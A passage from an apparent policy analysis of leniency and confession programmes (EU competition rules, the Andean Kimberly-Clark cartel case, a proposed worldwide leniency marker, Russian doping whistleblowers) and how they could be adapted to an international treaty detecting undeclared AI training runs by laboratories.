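The rule has gaps. It covers statements written for the application but not existing records such as emails and contracts. In an AI case, it would protect the account North's lawyers wrote but not North's job schedules and chip logs, which would fall under the more general rules on exchanging evidence. An applicant can also be in the receiving authority's queue without being first, as DHL was in Italy. When a national authority starts investigating, it must inform the Commission, so other authorities may learn that a case exists without seeing the confession.

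The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach. It would give the United States and China all the information that the international body receives, because a government may need to know at once about a dangerous training run. A treaty could meet that need and still protect confessors by letting the body share the facts required to stop a run, such as its location, while withholding the confessor's statement from any regulator with which the confessor had not filed. This restriction would be harder to enforce than the EU rule, because an intelligence agency could act on a leaked confession without showing it to anyone. A competition authority that wants to fine a firm must eventually show its evidence, and a court can examine where that evidence came from.

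### Adapting the summary application to AI

Suppose an AI treaty obliged each member state to accept summary applications. On Monday morning North's lawyers would file with the international body and, a few minutes later, with both national regulators. South's filings that afternoon would come second in all three queues. Each regulator would go by when it received North's filing, and would not have to honour a date recorded by the international body or a foreign government. States that distrusted each other might accept this more readily than a binding marker, whose date and rank other authorities must honour.

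The EU rules would need some changes. The treaty should drop the minimum of four affected countries, because two laboratories in two countries could carry out a serious AI breach. It would also have to define the scope of a filing by training runs, data centres and dates instead of products and territories. If North later found in its records that the hidden run had used a third data centre, the treaty could let it add that detail and keep its original filing date. Any separate run could get a new date, which would leave other laboratories a reason to report it. The international body should also have a fixed deadline for deciding whether to handle a case, because the year that DHL waited is longer than many training runs take.

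Other parts of the EU system would be much harder to reproduce. DHL lost, but it could challenge the Italian authority in an Italian court, and that court could ask the Court of Justice for a ruling that bound every member state. The ruling came eight and a half years after DHL's first Italian filing. A worldwide AI agreement could not count on having a common court, even one that slow. Without one, if a national regulator recorded North's filing a day late, North could complain to its own government, but that government might not want the mistake corrected.

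The Commission can also remove a case from a national authority without any parliament passing a law. But summary applications required each member state to write the directive into national law, and every rule in an AI treaty might require the same step.

EU authorities also have to trust each other to an unusual degree. Under the directive, an authority may inspect a firm on behalf of an authority in another member state, and it must usually collect a foreign fine on request when the firm lacks sufficient assets in the country that imposed it. It can refuse if the request is defective or plainly contrary to its country's public policy. Member states must also protect their authorities from political instructions in individual cases. The EU imposed these duties partly because cooperation had been working badly. According to the recitals, firms operating across borders could avoid fines in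 most member states by having no legal presence there.

Rival governments would start with far less trust, and a summary application requires sensitive information. North would have to tell South's regulator who took part in the run and where the evidence was. A filing about a freight cartel might disclose an office in Milan, but one about an AI run could disclose the location of an undeclared data centre holding a model that a foreign government might want to steal. North's own government might forbid the filing for that reason, even if that government had nothing to do with the breach.

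## The Andean toilet paper cartel: national immunity ignored by a regional body

Kimberly-Clark, the American maker of tissues and toilet paper, confessed to price-fixing in Colombia, Peru and Ecuador. The General Secretariat of the Andean Community, the trade bloc that those three countries form with Bolivia, then fined the company. The Secretariat enforces the bloc's own competition rules, Decision 608, alongside the national authorities. Kimberly-Clark could not have avoided the regional fine by filing a fuller application, as DHL might have done in Italy, because Decision 608 had no leniency programme and therefore no queue to join.

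### Confessions in three countries

Most of the chronology comes from *Analysis of Leniency Programs in the Andean Region and Decision 608* (2025), an opinion that Kimberly-Clark requested from George Washington University's Competition & Innovation Lab. Kimberly-Clark executives learned in 2013 and 2014 that some employees in the region had been breaking competition law, and the company decided to report itself in each country.

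In Colombia, Kimberly-Clark's local company and its rival Productos Familia confessed during the preliminary phase of an investigation. The Colombian authority set Kimberly-Clark's fine in 2016 and waived all of it because the company had confessed first. Peru's authority also gave Kimberly-Clark full immunity, and it cut the fine of a second producer, Protisa, by 50%.

In Ecuador, Kimberly-Clark's local company applied for leniency on 24 June 2014, and the authority classified its evidence as confidential. Inspectors visited the company's offices in July. The authority opened a formal investigation in May 2015 and closed it that November for lack of evidence, even though the company had confessed. It imposed no fine, so there was nothing for immunity to cancel.

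| Authority | Kimberly-Clark's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | First to confess | Fine of 68.95 billion pesos, waived in full (2016) |
| Peru | Confessed under the national programme | Fine of 171.66 million soles, waived in full (2017) |
| Ecuador | Applied for leniency in June 2014 | Case closed without a fine (2015) |
| Andean Community | No programme to apply to | Fine of $18.3 million (2018), reduced to $17.06 million (2021) |

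Nine days after closing the case, the Ecuadorian authority opened a new file. On 14 October 2016 it declassified the material from Kimberly-Clark's application without telling the company. It relied on an internal rule it had adopted in December 2015, eighteen months after the confession. On 19 October it withdrew from the case because the conduct might have had effects across borders. The next day it asked the Secretariat to investigate, and Kimberly-Clark found out four weeks later.

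The Secretaría General de la Comunidad Andina's *Resolución N° 2006* (2018), which imposed the fine, records that the Ecuadorian authority certified on 10 November 2016 that it had already declassified the documents. The opinion's own summary is therefore wrong to say that the Secretariat declassified them in late 2022. The authority that had received the confession broke the promise of confidentiality, and the regional body then used what it was given.

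### The Secretariat's case

The Secretariat opened its investigation on 11 November 2016, the day after it received the certificate. On 22 November Kimberly-Clark's Ecuadorian company asked it to keep the material confidential, and the Secretariat refused within three days. In December it did grant confidentiality to Familia, which had offered voluntary commitments in the hope of settling the case. The Secretariat later explained that Ecuador had submitted Kimberly-Clark's documents as public and had not requested protection for them. In practice, the authority that forwarded the confession, rather than the company that made it, controlled its confidentiality.

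In May 2018 the Secretariat fined both groups. It found that they had fixed prices from January 2006 until at least December 2013, under an agreement that began in Colombia and affected the market in Ecuador. This was the bloc's first penalty for a cross-border breach under Decision 608.

Kimberly-Clark had argued that Ecuador's complaint was plainly illegal because the authority had denounced a company for acts that the company had revealed in return for immunity. The Secretariat replied that it had no power to review a national authority's decision to declassify documents, and that it had to presume the decision was lawful until someone with the power to annul it did so.

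The Secretaría General de la Comunidad Andina also relied on a certification by Ecuador's authority that the documents came from an "investigative" file, not a leniency file. Kimberly-Clark answered that no rule had required a separate leniency file when it confessed, and that the authority had created the requirement only in April 2016, after closing the investigation. The Secretariat rejected this argument and added that the kind of file would make no difference.

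Two of the documents were written statements by Palacio and Hincapié, whom Kimberly-Clark described as participants in its application. The company argued that its immunity under Ecuador's programme extended to individuals who cooperated. The Secretariat answered that the company had no authority to speak for the two men, that neither was a party to the case, and that both had written their statements voluntarily. It also said that a company could not claim the human right against self-incrimination for itself.

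The Secretariat even held that Palacio's statement was already public. Kimberly-Clark had obtained an apostille, a certificate that lets a document signed in one country be used in another, and the Secretariat found the statement in the Colombian foreign ministry's online register. Kimberly-Clark objected that an apostille certifies only the official's signature, and that nobody could open the record without already having its code. Anyone who confesses in several countries may need such certificates, so the Secretariat's reading would penalise them for ordinary paperwork.

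In September 2018, four months after the fine, an administrative court in Guayaquil annulled the declassification, holding that the Ecuadorian authority had violated the company's rights to due process and a defence. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab criticises the Secretariat for using the evidence in both of its decisions "notwithstanding" this judgment. The criticism is fair only for the second decision, in November 2021, since the first came before the judgment. In the second decision, the Secretariat upheld the fine but reduced it by $1.24 million, or about 7%.

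By then Ecuador's position had shifted. In 2019 its competition authority adopted a rule that it must get an applicant's permission before disclosing leniency material to an international authority. In August 2023 a government minister wrote to the Secretariat, expressing concern that the Secretariat had opened the case using information confidential under Ecuadorian law. But on 19 September 2024 the Andean Community's Court of Justice upheld the penalties on both groups in two final judgments.

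### Independent source and good faith

In court, Kimberly-Clark relied on the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which a court excludes evidence that an authority obtained unlawfully and any further evidence it led to. The company argued that if the declassification was unlawful, the regional case had resulted from an unlawful act. The Court accepted the evidence under two exceptions to the doctrine, independent source and good faith.

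The independent source exception lets a court use evidence obtained independently of the unlawful act. *Andean Community Competition Case* (2025), a set of slides by Colombia's competition authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, for a United Nations working group, summarises the evidence the Court relied on. Emails that the Colombian authority had cited in its own decisions confirmed a regional agreement between managers of the two groups and indicated that Kimberly-Clark's parent company knew about the conduct. Witnesses described meetings at which managers from Colombia and Ecuador checked that everyone was keeping to the agreed prices. An economic analysis showed that the companies' prices moved in parallel.

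The GW lab objects that all the information ultimately came from Kimberly-Clark's confession. As a legal argument this goes too far, because the unlawful act was Ecuador's declassification, not the confession. Colombia had collected its evidence lawfully. It had raided companies and obtained a confession from a second company, Familia. A court could discard every page from Ecuador and still have much of Colombia's evidence.

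The exception accounts less well for how the case began. The Secretariat opened its investigation in November 2016 based on Ecuador's request, and the Colombian file did not arrive until 1 March 2017. According to the GW lab, the Court thought the untainted evidence was enough to open the case as well as to prove it. Colombia had decided its own case in 2016, so the Secretariat might have known some of the findings before it received the file. It might also have found the cartel unaided. The Andean Community's *Ex officio Investigations* (2024), by two members of the Secretariat's antitrust unit, describes how the Secretariat watches national cases for signs of regional conduct. But it acknowledges that such conduct is hard to spot and that the Secretariat also depends on requests from national authorities.

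The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce's slides are more troubling for a company deciding whether to confess, because they give the leniency programme as the starting point of the Colombian investigation. Although the evidence did not depend on what Ecuador had done wrong, it did depend on Kimberly-Clark's decision to confess. If a company confesses in three countries and one authority leaks, a court can treat the other two authorities' files as untainted and use them against the company, even though it helped to create them.

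The Court's other ground was that the Secretariat had acted in good faith, because Ecuador's authority had certified that the documents did not come from a leniency file. This makes some sense, since courts exclude evidence partly to discourage officials from breaking the law, and the Secretariat broke no law by believing the certificate.

The Secretariat's good faith is easier to accept for November 2016 than for later years. Kimberly-Clark asked for confidentiality eleven days after the case opened, and in May 2017 it drew the Secretariat's attention to its lawsuits in Ecuador. In its 2018 decision, the Secretariat acknowledged that the headings of the two men's statements showed an intention to benefit from the company's leniency application. An Ecuadorian court had annulled the declassification before the 2021 decision. If the Secretariat had begun with an honest mistake, it could have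 set the documents aside at any of these points and relied on the Colombian evidence alone.

A good faith exception between two authorities also lets the national authority break its promise without consequences for either. It can describe the documents as ordinary evidence and pass them on, and the regional body can use them because it believed the description. In this case, the authority that broke the promise was also the complainant, and it got the penalty it had asked for.

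### The double jeopardy dispute

Kimberly-Clark also complained of double jeopardy, or being punished twice for the same offence. The Andean Community paper rejects this, arguing that regional and national law "can and should coexist", even when both authorities investigate the same facts, because the regional penalty protects the common market and the national one protects a national market. It adds that overlapping laws make penalties a stronger deterrent.

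The Court answered more narrowly that the cross-border cartel differed from the matters that national authorities had decided. The Secretariat had based its fines on effects in Ecuador. Colombia and Peru had each granted immunity for their own market, while Ecuador had closed its case without penalising Kimberly-Clark. On this view, the company had never received immunity for the harm that the Secretariat punished, and no one had been held responsible for the years in which Ecuadorian shoppers overpaid.

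The GW lab replies that there was no regional cartel, only separate national ones, as Colombia's authority had concluded. It maintains that the Secretariat may act only when a practice has real effects in at least two member states. The text of Decision 608 that it quotes does not support this. Article 5 applies the two-country minimum to conduct outside the bloc. For conduct inside the bloc, effects in one member state are enough, unless the conduct also originated in that same state. An agreement made in Colombia that raised prices in Ecuador seems to meet this test.

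The lab's two complaints are also hard to combine. If the Ecuadorian cartel was separate from the Colombian one, a fine for it did not punish the company again for its conduct in Colombia. The double jeopardy complaint is stronger if managers in Colombia made a single agreement that was carried out in both countries. But that is how the Secretariat describes the facts, and those facts give it jurisdiction.

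The result harms a confessor whichever description is correct. The officials' argument about deterrence applies to companies deciding whether to form a cartel, but not to members of an existing cartel deciding whether to report it.

Kimberly-Clark still did better than if it had paid every fine. At the exchange rates in the GW opinion, Colombia and Peru together waived about $78 million, more than four times the regional fine. But the company might have paid nothing had it stayed silent and escaped detection. A company with a cartel only in Ecuador, run from Colombia, would have had no waived fines to offset the loss.

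### The effect on later confessions

Peru's government argued before the Court that the decisions would weaken leniency programmes across the region. The Court found the evidence insufficient, but the harm may still have occurred, since a company that decides not to confess leaves no record for a government to produce in court.

The GW lab's only statistic is an OECD finding that leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. The figure is a poor test of the Andean case because most of those jurisdictions are outside the region and the period starts three years before the Secretariat imposed its fine. The opinion contains no count of applications in Colombia, Ecuador or Peru. Even a regional fall would be hard to interpret, because fewer applications could mean that companies were forming fewer cartels or that authorities had become less likely to catch them.

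The authorities' own reactions are better evidence. Ecuador changed its disclosure rules within three years of the referral. According to the GW lab, the Colombian and Peruvian authorities later warned that simultaneous national and regional decisions could make leniency less reliable. In April 2025 the Colombian authority ended its slides by asking whether the Andean Community needed its own leniency programmes and how it could protect undisclosed information. A month later, when the GW lab published its opinion, Decision 608 still had no rules on either. The lab recommends a regional programme, a ban on forwarding leniency material without the applicant's consent, and a rule that national immunity blocks a regional fine for the same facts.

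### A rule on national immunity for an AI agreement

The gap in Decision 608 was harmless at first. When the member states adopted the decision in March 2005, Ecuador had no national competition law and so had no leniency promise to break. Ecuador later created a leniency programme, but the regional rules did not change. By the time the conflict appeared, any answer would decide whether two particular groups of companies paid millions of dollars. An AI agreement could easily end up in the same position if its treaty does not mention leniency and national regulators later add their own programmes. Its members would find it much easier to agree on a rule before the international body has its first case, while they do not yet know whose laboratory will be involved.

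They would need the rule even if the body could not fine anyone. Suppose North, one of the two laboratories that split an undeclared training run, confesses to its own regulator and receives immunity. The regulator sends the job schedules to the international body, which reports a breach to all members. South's regulator can then fine North using proof that North supplied, which would leave North no better off than Kimberly-Clark was.

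The Andean Court's answer on double jeopardy would do more damage under an AI treaty than it did in the toilet paper case. Higher toilet paper prices in Bogotá and in Quito hurt different customers, so an authority can divide the harm by country. A secret training run creates a single danger shared by all member states. If each state could treat that danger as a separate offence on its own territory, North could face as many fines as the treaty had members. Immunity under the treaty should therefore cover the training run itself, wherever its effects might occur.

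To protect North, the treaty would also have to restrict the penalty, because protecting the confession as a document would not be enough. The EU's limits on passing leniency statements between authorities would have kept the Secretariat from getting Kimberly-Clark's Ecuadorian papers, but the Secretariat also obtained Colombia's public case file. Under the treaty, the international body could use North's evidence to stop the run and to build a case against South. As long as North kept cooperating, the body could not use evidence from any source to penalise North for that run, or invite a member state to do so.

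Ecuador's handling of the case also shows that a regulator may never decide whether to grant immunity. If protection began only with a formal grant, a regulator could close its file, as Ecuador's did, and leave the confessor exposed. Protection could instead begin when the regulator accepts a marker, and continue if the regulator drops the case through no fault of the confessor.

The international body should also not have to rely on a label. The rules could require a regulator that forwards evidence to declare whether any of it came from a confessor, and require the body to notify that confessor before using it. If the evidence concerned an ongoing run, the body might need to act first and give notice afterwards. If the declaration turned out to be false, the body could keep its case against the other participants but would have to drop any penalty against the confessor. That would preserve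 the sensible part of the good faith exception without penalizing the confessor for a regulator's mistake.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens when a national court disagrees with the international body. Article 35 of Decision 608 leaves governments to carry out the Secretariat's penalties. The GW lab concludes that Ecuador cannot lawfully enforce a fine based on evidence that an Ecuadorian court rejected. An AI body would probably depend on national enforcement too. If it ignored a national promise of immunity, it might impose a fine that no court in the confessor's country would collect.

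If the treaty recognised national immunity, a regulator could grant it on easy terms to a favoured laboratory, and every other member state would have to accept the result. The treaty could reduce that risk by recognising immunity only if the laboratory had stopped the run when told to, disclosed all its sites and partners, and allowed the regulator to give the international body enough information to check the stop and the disclosures.

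## The proposal for one worldwide marker in cartel cases

Kimberly-Clark confessed separately in Colombia, Peru and Ecuador because a place in one country's queue gave it no place in the others. In 2012 John Taladay, a competition lawyer in Washington, proposed letting a firm reserve first place with many authorities through a single filing. His article, *Time for a Global "One-Stop Shop" for Leniency Markers*, appeared in the American Bar Association's magazine *Antitrust*. Business groups promoted the idea for several years, but competition authorities never put it into practice.

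Taladay started from the problem that companies seldom know where a cartel operated when they first discover it. A company can apply in two or three countries and risk losing first place elsewhere, or hire lawyers in dozens of countries that the cartel may never have reached. Each new lawyer adds to the risk of a leak. A local law firm must learn the cartel members' names to check that it doesn't already represent one of them, and several law firms may hear the names before one can take the case.

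Evidence is also weaker when different firms confess first in different countries, because each authority then depends on a witness who is holding something back. A firm with immunity in the United States but not in Korea has a reason to confess fully to the American authorities and play down the same facts to the Korean ones. A rival that confessed first in Korea has a reason to do the opposite.

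### Filing once with a clearinghouse

Under Taladay's plan, the firm's lawyers would contact a clearinghouse agency, which could be the US Justice Department, the European Commission or both. They would identify the firm, explain why it suspects a cartel, and describe the cartel's members, products, territories, duration and conduct. The clearinghouse would check that the filing was complete and send the other authorities an alert with an official date and time. The firm would then hold first place for a common initial period of at least 30 to 45 days.

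The single filing would replace only the first step, and the firm would still have to perfect its marker with each authority under that country's own rules. A firm that wanted immunity in 20 countries could therefore face 20 sets of evidence requirements. If it needed more time, it might have to ask each authority for an extension, because Taladay did not think the members had to agree on extensions before starting.

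Authorities could choose whether to join, and firms could choose which members to alert. In Taladay's example, 30 authorities have joined and the firm selects 20. Only those 20 receive the alert, and first place at the other ten stays open to anyone. Later confessors could not use the system and would apply country by country.

A participating authority would promise the firm only the first chance to meet its requirements. It would still decide whether the firm was eligible, whether the evidence was good enough and whether to grant immunity. An authority that already held a rival's marker for the same conduct could reject the new one on its own territory but not cancel it elsewhere. Authorities that decide case by case whether to grant a marker, as the European Commission does, could still refuse one, so the marker's date would bind some members much more firmly than others.

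### Later versions

The Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which represents business at the OECD, presented the plan to competition officials in December 2014. BIAC's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs* (2014) kept nearly all of Taladay's design and added an argument aimed at smaller authorities, that a single filing would make it easy for firms to include countries they now leave out. More than 50 countries had cartel enforcement regimes, but in an informal poll of 150 experienced cartel lawyers, none had worked on a case with more than ten leniency applications.

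BIAC also claimed that the system would prevent different countries from having different first applicants. This is an overstatement, because a rival might already have filed directly in Brazil, or the firm might have left Brazil off its list.

Other versions changed where the firm would file or what the filing would do. The OECD secretariat's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014) described a variant in which any participating authority could receive the application. Two rivals might then file with different authorities at almost the same moment, a risk that a single clearinghouse would reduce. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) presented its version in Colombia in October 2015, according to Clifford Chance's *ICN discusses international anti-cartel enforcement* (2015). Lacerda's *The Leniency Programs and the Creation of a One-Stop Shop for Markers* (2014) proposed that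 an international organisation issue the marker and keep a database for national authorities to consult.

| Version | Where the firm files | Effect at other authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Taladay and BIAC | A clearinghouse agency | First place at the authorities the firm selects, unless a rival is already ahead there |
| OECD secretariat's variant | Any participating authority | Participating authorities reject later applications for first place |
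| ICC | An authority in one country | The marker takes effect wherever the cartel operates |
| Lacerda | An international organisation | National authorities check the database before granting a marker or accepting an application |

Taladay took his precedent from patents. An inventor can file one international application, and patent offices in more than 140 countries will recognise its filing date but decide for themselves whether to grant a patent. In a footnote, he mentioned a leniency system that would follow the patent model more closely, with a marker date that other countries would respect. He did not develop the idea, partly because it would need some way to make the applicant move quickly. Delay does more harm in a cartel case than in a patent application, because a slow applicant keeps everyone else out of first place while the cartel may still be running.

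All of these plans leave prosecution to each country. In *Towards Rationalizing Multiple Competition Policy Enforcement Procedures*, Budzinski (2014) considered the more ambitious idea of a lead jurisdiction, which would create a single venue for prosecuting an international cartel.

### Objections from competition officials

William Baer, then head of the US Antitrust Division, chaired the 2014 discussion. He found the idea potentially appealing but doubted it was achievable at that point, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Markers* (2015). He also questioned whether deterrence required every affected country to act. BIAC replied that it was not asking for that, but said more authorities could sometimes collect more evidence.

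The EU delegation reported that European authorities had already discussed a single marker and run into serious difficulties. To confirm that first place was free, an agency would have to find out whether anyone had already reported all or part of the conduct in any affected country. These inquiries would take time and expose a secret investigation to more officials. Taladay's design avoids some of these problems by issuing the date first and letting authorities object afterwards, but the firm would not know how much protection its marker gave until the last authority had replied.

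Authorities also struggle to decide where one cartel ends and another begins. The Australian delegation warned that an authority that treats two cartels as one lets the first applicant block others from immunity for both, and that it may reward two members of the same cartel if it treats one cartel as two. When in doubt, the Australians say no marker is available. DHL's dispute over road freight in Italy was also about the scope of a filing, and it involved only two authorities.

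Canada's delegation pointed out that in countries with criminal penalties, a prosecutor often makes the final decision on immunity. Taladay would require firms to provide the information on the longer European list at the start, reasoning that an authority which needs less information would not object to receiving more. But the US delegation told the meeting that it had deliberately chosen speed over completeness, because an early report lets it stop the cartel sooner. A firm that had to gather everything on the European list first might come forward later.

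Deadlines look easier to reconcile. Japan generally allows only two weeks to perfect a marker, well short of Taladay's minimum. But according to the OECD secretariat's paper, Japan may allow one or two months in complex cases or those with foreign applicants, which are the cases a worldwide marker would serve.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. The secretariat thought authorities might refuse to join a system whose other members could not keep a secret or would not coordinate their searches. It suggested starting with a small group that already trusted one another, and noted that firms take a similar risk today when they approach authorities one by one. It did not address the risk created by written records. Most applicants to the European Commission confess orally, and the US Justice Department generally grants markers orally, because applicants fear that the cartel's victims could obtain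 written communications and use them in damages suits. A written alert to 20 authorities would create the kind of document these applicants try to avoid, and the proposals do not explain how to prevent this.

A firm might also alert authorities that had no reason to hear from it. Taladay cites an estimate by Scott Hammond, then a senior official at the Antitrust Division, that a third of American leniency applicants never perfect their markers, often because they look more closely and find they did nothing unlawful. Under the worldwide system, a false alarm could reach 20 authorities, which would still know about it after the firm withdrew its marker. The firm could limit the alert by choosing fewer countries, but it would have to choose before it knew where the cartel operated, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve.

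Taladay expected officials to worry about sovereignty. He replied that most marker rules are agency procedures, which authorities can change without new legislation, and that every authority would keep its discretion over immunity. Discretion can be useful when another authority is better placed to handle a case. The European Commission rarely refuses a marker, but it has done so for this reason when the other authority was in the EU. But each power an authority keeps makes the worldwide marker less valuable to the firm. BIAC acknowledged that the system would probably work best if authorities granted the marker unconditionally.

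### Why the proposal stalled

The published accounts of these meetings record no formal vote against the worldwide marker. It seems to have stalled because the authorities it depended on were unconvinced. Taladay wrote that the system could not work without the American and EU authorities, and in 2014 both Baer and the EU delegation stressed the practical obstacles. Canada, which Taladay had also suggested as a possible early member, called the aim worthy but questioned whether the system would make anything more efficient. BIAC acknowledged the difficulties and referred the delegates to its written submission.

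The supporters also lacked evidence that a single marker would bring in confessions that authorities would otherwise miss. The secretariat made a rough estimate that, if cartels cause billions of dollars of harm a year, catching one extra cartel for every hundred could save tens of millions, more than the annual budget of a medium-sized competition authority. But the estimate assumes that a single marker would help authorities catch more cartels, which was the point in dispute.

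Authorities instead tried to make their separate programmes more alike. The International Competition Network, a forum for competition agencies, surveyed its members' leniency practices in 2018 and produced a guide to good practice in 2019, according to Competition Policy International's *ICN Column September 2020* (2020). When the OECD returned to the subject in June 2018, its business committee, BIAC, again asked for a single filing, this time to establish a "priority date", in its *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018). The OECD's *Executive Summary of the roundtable on Challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2019) favours more similar marker requirements, aligned deadlines and joint witness interviews, but does not include a single marker among its key points.

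In April 2016, the ICC launched a manual to help firms file separate applications under the existing system, and it promoted its single-marker proposal at the same event (ICC, 2016). The manual's third edition, from 2022, covers more than 40 countries.

### The fall in leniency applications

Firms have been confessing less often, which might seem to support a single marker. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that most regions shared in the 58% fall in leniency applications across OECD jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, the figure the GW lab cited in the Andean case. EU applications fell by almost half between 2014 and 2016, according to trade press figures quoted by Covington (2017). More recent evidence is patchier. The Legal 500's *EU Cartels* (2025), a guide for practitioners, describes EU applications as still declining. But Jones Day's *No Blankets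 Allowed* reports that the Commission's cartel chief has said Asian companies are applying again after several years in which none did.

At least 44 jurisdictions adopted leniency programmes between 1999 and 2011, so the number of queues grew fastest before applications began to fall. This delay makes it harder to attribute the fall to multiple filing, but it doesn't rule that explanation out, because a new programme may take years to become a real threat to foreign firms.

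The OECD figure also counts applications rather than cartels. It presumably includes purely national cartels, whose members have only one queue to join. If the total adds up what each authority received, a firm that reports one cartel in ten countries adds ten applications. If such firms started filing in only six countries to save money, their applications would fall by 40% even though authorities still learned of every cartel.

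Lawyers and business groups more often blame damages claims for the declining interest in leniency, because a confession can spare a firm the fine but leave it exposed to lawsuits from its customers. BIAC itself acknowledged in 2018 that people often name this as the dominant reason, and The Legal 500 gives the same explanation for the EU. Participants in the OECD's 2018 roundtable also pointed to the growing demands that authorities place on applicants. A worldwide marker would not remove those demands or the exposure to lawsuits.

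The US Justice Department told the same roundtable that filing in many countries had become more expensive but that the benefits still outweighed the costs, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Challenges and Co-ordination* (2019). Korea's experience suggests that a programme's rules matter a great deal. The Korean authority detected about one cartel a year through leniency until 2005, when it guaranteed full immunity to the first applicant. From then until 2016, leniency accounted for around 65% of its cartel cases.

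A better test would compare confessions about national cartels with confessions about international ones. If the international ones had fallen much faster, filing in several countries would be a more plausible cause. But a firm that confesses in more countries usually also faces more damages claims, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the filings.

### Adapting the worldwide marker to an AI agreement

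Some of the officials' objections would be weaker under an AI treaty. Competition authorities have to reconcile dozens of existing programmes, but the treaty could define one breach, one list of required information and one deadline before national regulators had their own procedures to defend. The international body would be the natural place to file. Its register would start empty, and if regulators had to enter every marker they granted, the body could check that register alone to see whether anyone was already first in the queue. That would answer much of the EU delegation's objection.

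The body would still have to decide where one breach ends and another begins. Suppose North and South finish their undeclared run together, and South then secretly trains the resulting model for another month. If the body treats all of this training as one breach, North's marker also covers the extra month, which North may know nothing about, and a supplier that helped South during that month can no longer claim first place. The treaty could avoid this by treating later training as a separate breach if the confessor took no part in it.

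A single marker would also save less work under an AI agreement than in cartel cases. If the agreement began with five members, North's lawyers could send a short filing to all five regulators in a morning. The better reason for a single marker would be to prevent North and South from each being first in line at different regulators and then cooperating only partly.

Leaks would be far more dangerous than in a cartel case, because a government that had ordered a secret run could move the chips, wipe the logs and detain the engineers. Taladay's system would let North leave its own country off the alert, but South could then still claim first place there. North would have to choose between hiding its confession from its government and protecting itself from that government's penalties.

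Voluntary membership would also work badly. When a competition authority stays out of the worldwide marker, firms have to file one more application. Under an AI agreement, a state that planned to cheat would gain the most by staying out, so the treaty would have to require every member to take part. Regulators could also abuse discretion over markers. A regulator that wanted to protect South could reject North's filing as incomplete until South had filed its own.

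False alarms would also do more harm than in cartel cases, where a firm that withdraws its marker has wasted some of officials' time. If North's lawyers reported an illegal run and later found that it had stayed below the threshold, other governments might already have accused North's country of breaking the treaty.

Lacerda's database suits these conditions better than an alert. The international body would record North's marker without announcing it, and a national regulator would consult the database only when it received an application. The body could reply only that first place was taken. Even that would tell a suspicious government that someone had confessed, and the government could ask a friendly laboratory to file a sham application to find out. The body could make this riskier by requiring evidence of the applicant's own part in the breach before it answered.

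## Russian doping: confessing when the national agency took part

Russian athletes who wanted to admit to doping had fewer options than a cartel member, which can confess to another government if it distrusts one. The national agency and laboratory that should have caught the athletes were helping them cheat, and the international body above both had no clear power to investigate.

That body is the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999. Sports organisations and governments each provide half of its budget. WADA publishes the World Anti-Doping Code, a common set of rules that first took effect in 2004. It also accredits laboratories and monitors compliance. National anti-doping agencies and international sports federations do most of the testing and impose most of the bans. An AI agreement could easily divide the work the same way. Russia's national agency, RUSADA, was founded in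 2008. The international federation for athletics (track and field) was the IAAF, since renamed World Athletics.

### Two confessions to the world agency

In December 2012 the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, who had won Olympic silver that summer, emailed WADA. She wrote that she had taken banned drugs on instructions from Russian sports and anti-doping officials, and that the director of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, swapped athletes' steroid-laced urine for clean urine. A WADA lawyer called the accusations "relatively precise". WADA opened no inquiry and forwarded the email to athletics officials, including Russians she had accused, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Even with a confession of cheating, the world's doping watchdog did nothing* (2016), a syndicated New York Times investigation.

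Four months later the Russian athletics federation banned her for ten years. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, because she had just confessed to doping and the IAAF had caught her submitting someone else's urine in 2008. The international body had passed her confession down to the people she had accused, whereas in the Andean case a national authority passed a confession up to the regional body.

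Vitaly Stepanov had met WADA officials earlier, at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. He worked for RUSADA, where athletes and coaches offered him bribes to dispose of positive tests. He says he sent WADA about 200 emails over the following years and that many of the replies amounted to "Message received". In 3 Wire Sports' *WADA did not just sit idly by*, Olivier Niggli, then WADA's incoming director general, described a slower exchange, with two emails in 2010, a meeting in Boston in 2011 and more emails in 2012, and said there was no corroborating evidence.

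Stepanov was a whistleblower, but his wife Yuliya Stepanova, an 800-metre runner, was doping. He did not tell her about his contacts with WADA. In early 2013 the IAAF charged her on the basis of her biological passport, a record of blood values that can reveal doping without a positive drug test. She accepted a two-year ban and sent WADA a ten-page statement admitting she had used steroids and the blood-boosting hormone EPO between 2007 and 2012. Her husband asked WADA for time to collect more evidence, and she secretly recorded coaches and officials until November 2014. She had no reserved place during that time, unlike a cartel member with a marker.

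The Stepanovs explained in *Unfair decision based on wrong and untrue information* (2016) why they had not reported to anyone in Russia. They wrote that the sports ministry, the athletics federation, the police, the security service (FSB) and the national anti-doping agency (RUSADA) had all taken part in cover-ups. The police had paid Stepanova a salary, which the couple saw as payment for silence. When a state can reward silence and punish disclosure, participants are much less afraid that someone else will confess first.

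Telling the IAAF would have been no safer. WADA kept the Stepanovs' information from it. This proved wise, because a French court later convicted Lamine Diack, the IAAF's president at the time, of corruption connected with covering up Russian doping.

In a 2018 statement quoted by Sports Integrity Initiative (2018), WADA argued that the 2009 version of the Code made it a "facilitator" that had to pass information to the relevant organisations. It had withheld the Stepanovs' reports because sharing them with RUSADA and the IAAF would have endangered the couple. That explains its caution in 2013, but also shows that it could have withheld Pishchalnikova's email a few months earlier. An athlete deciding whether to confess could not have predicted whether WADA would pass on her confession or withhold it.

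### Why the evidence went to a journalist

WADA hired its first chief investigator, Jack Robertson, in 2011. He had come from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, where he could compel people to testify, but he had no such power at WADA and almost no staff. In early 2014 he suggested that Stepanov contact Hajo Seppelt, a reporter for the German broadcaster ARD. Robertson told ProPublica that he expected Seppelt's film to be so sensational that WADA "would have no choice but to commit the resources".

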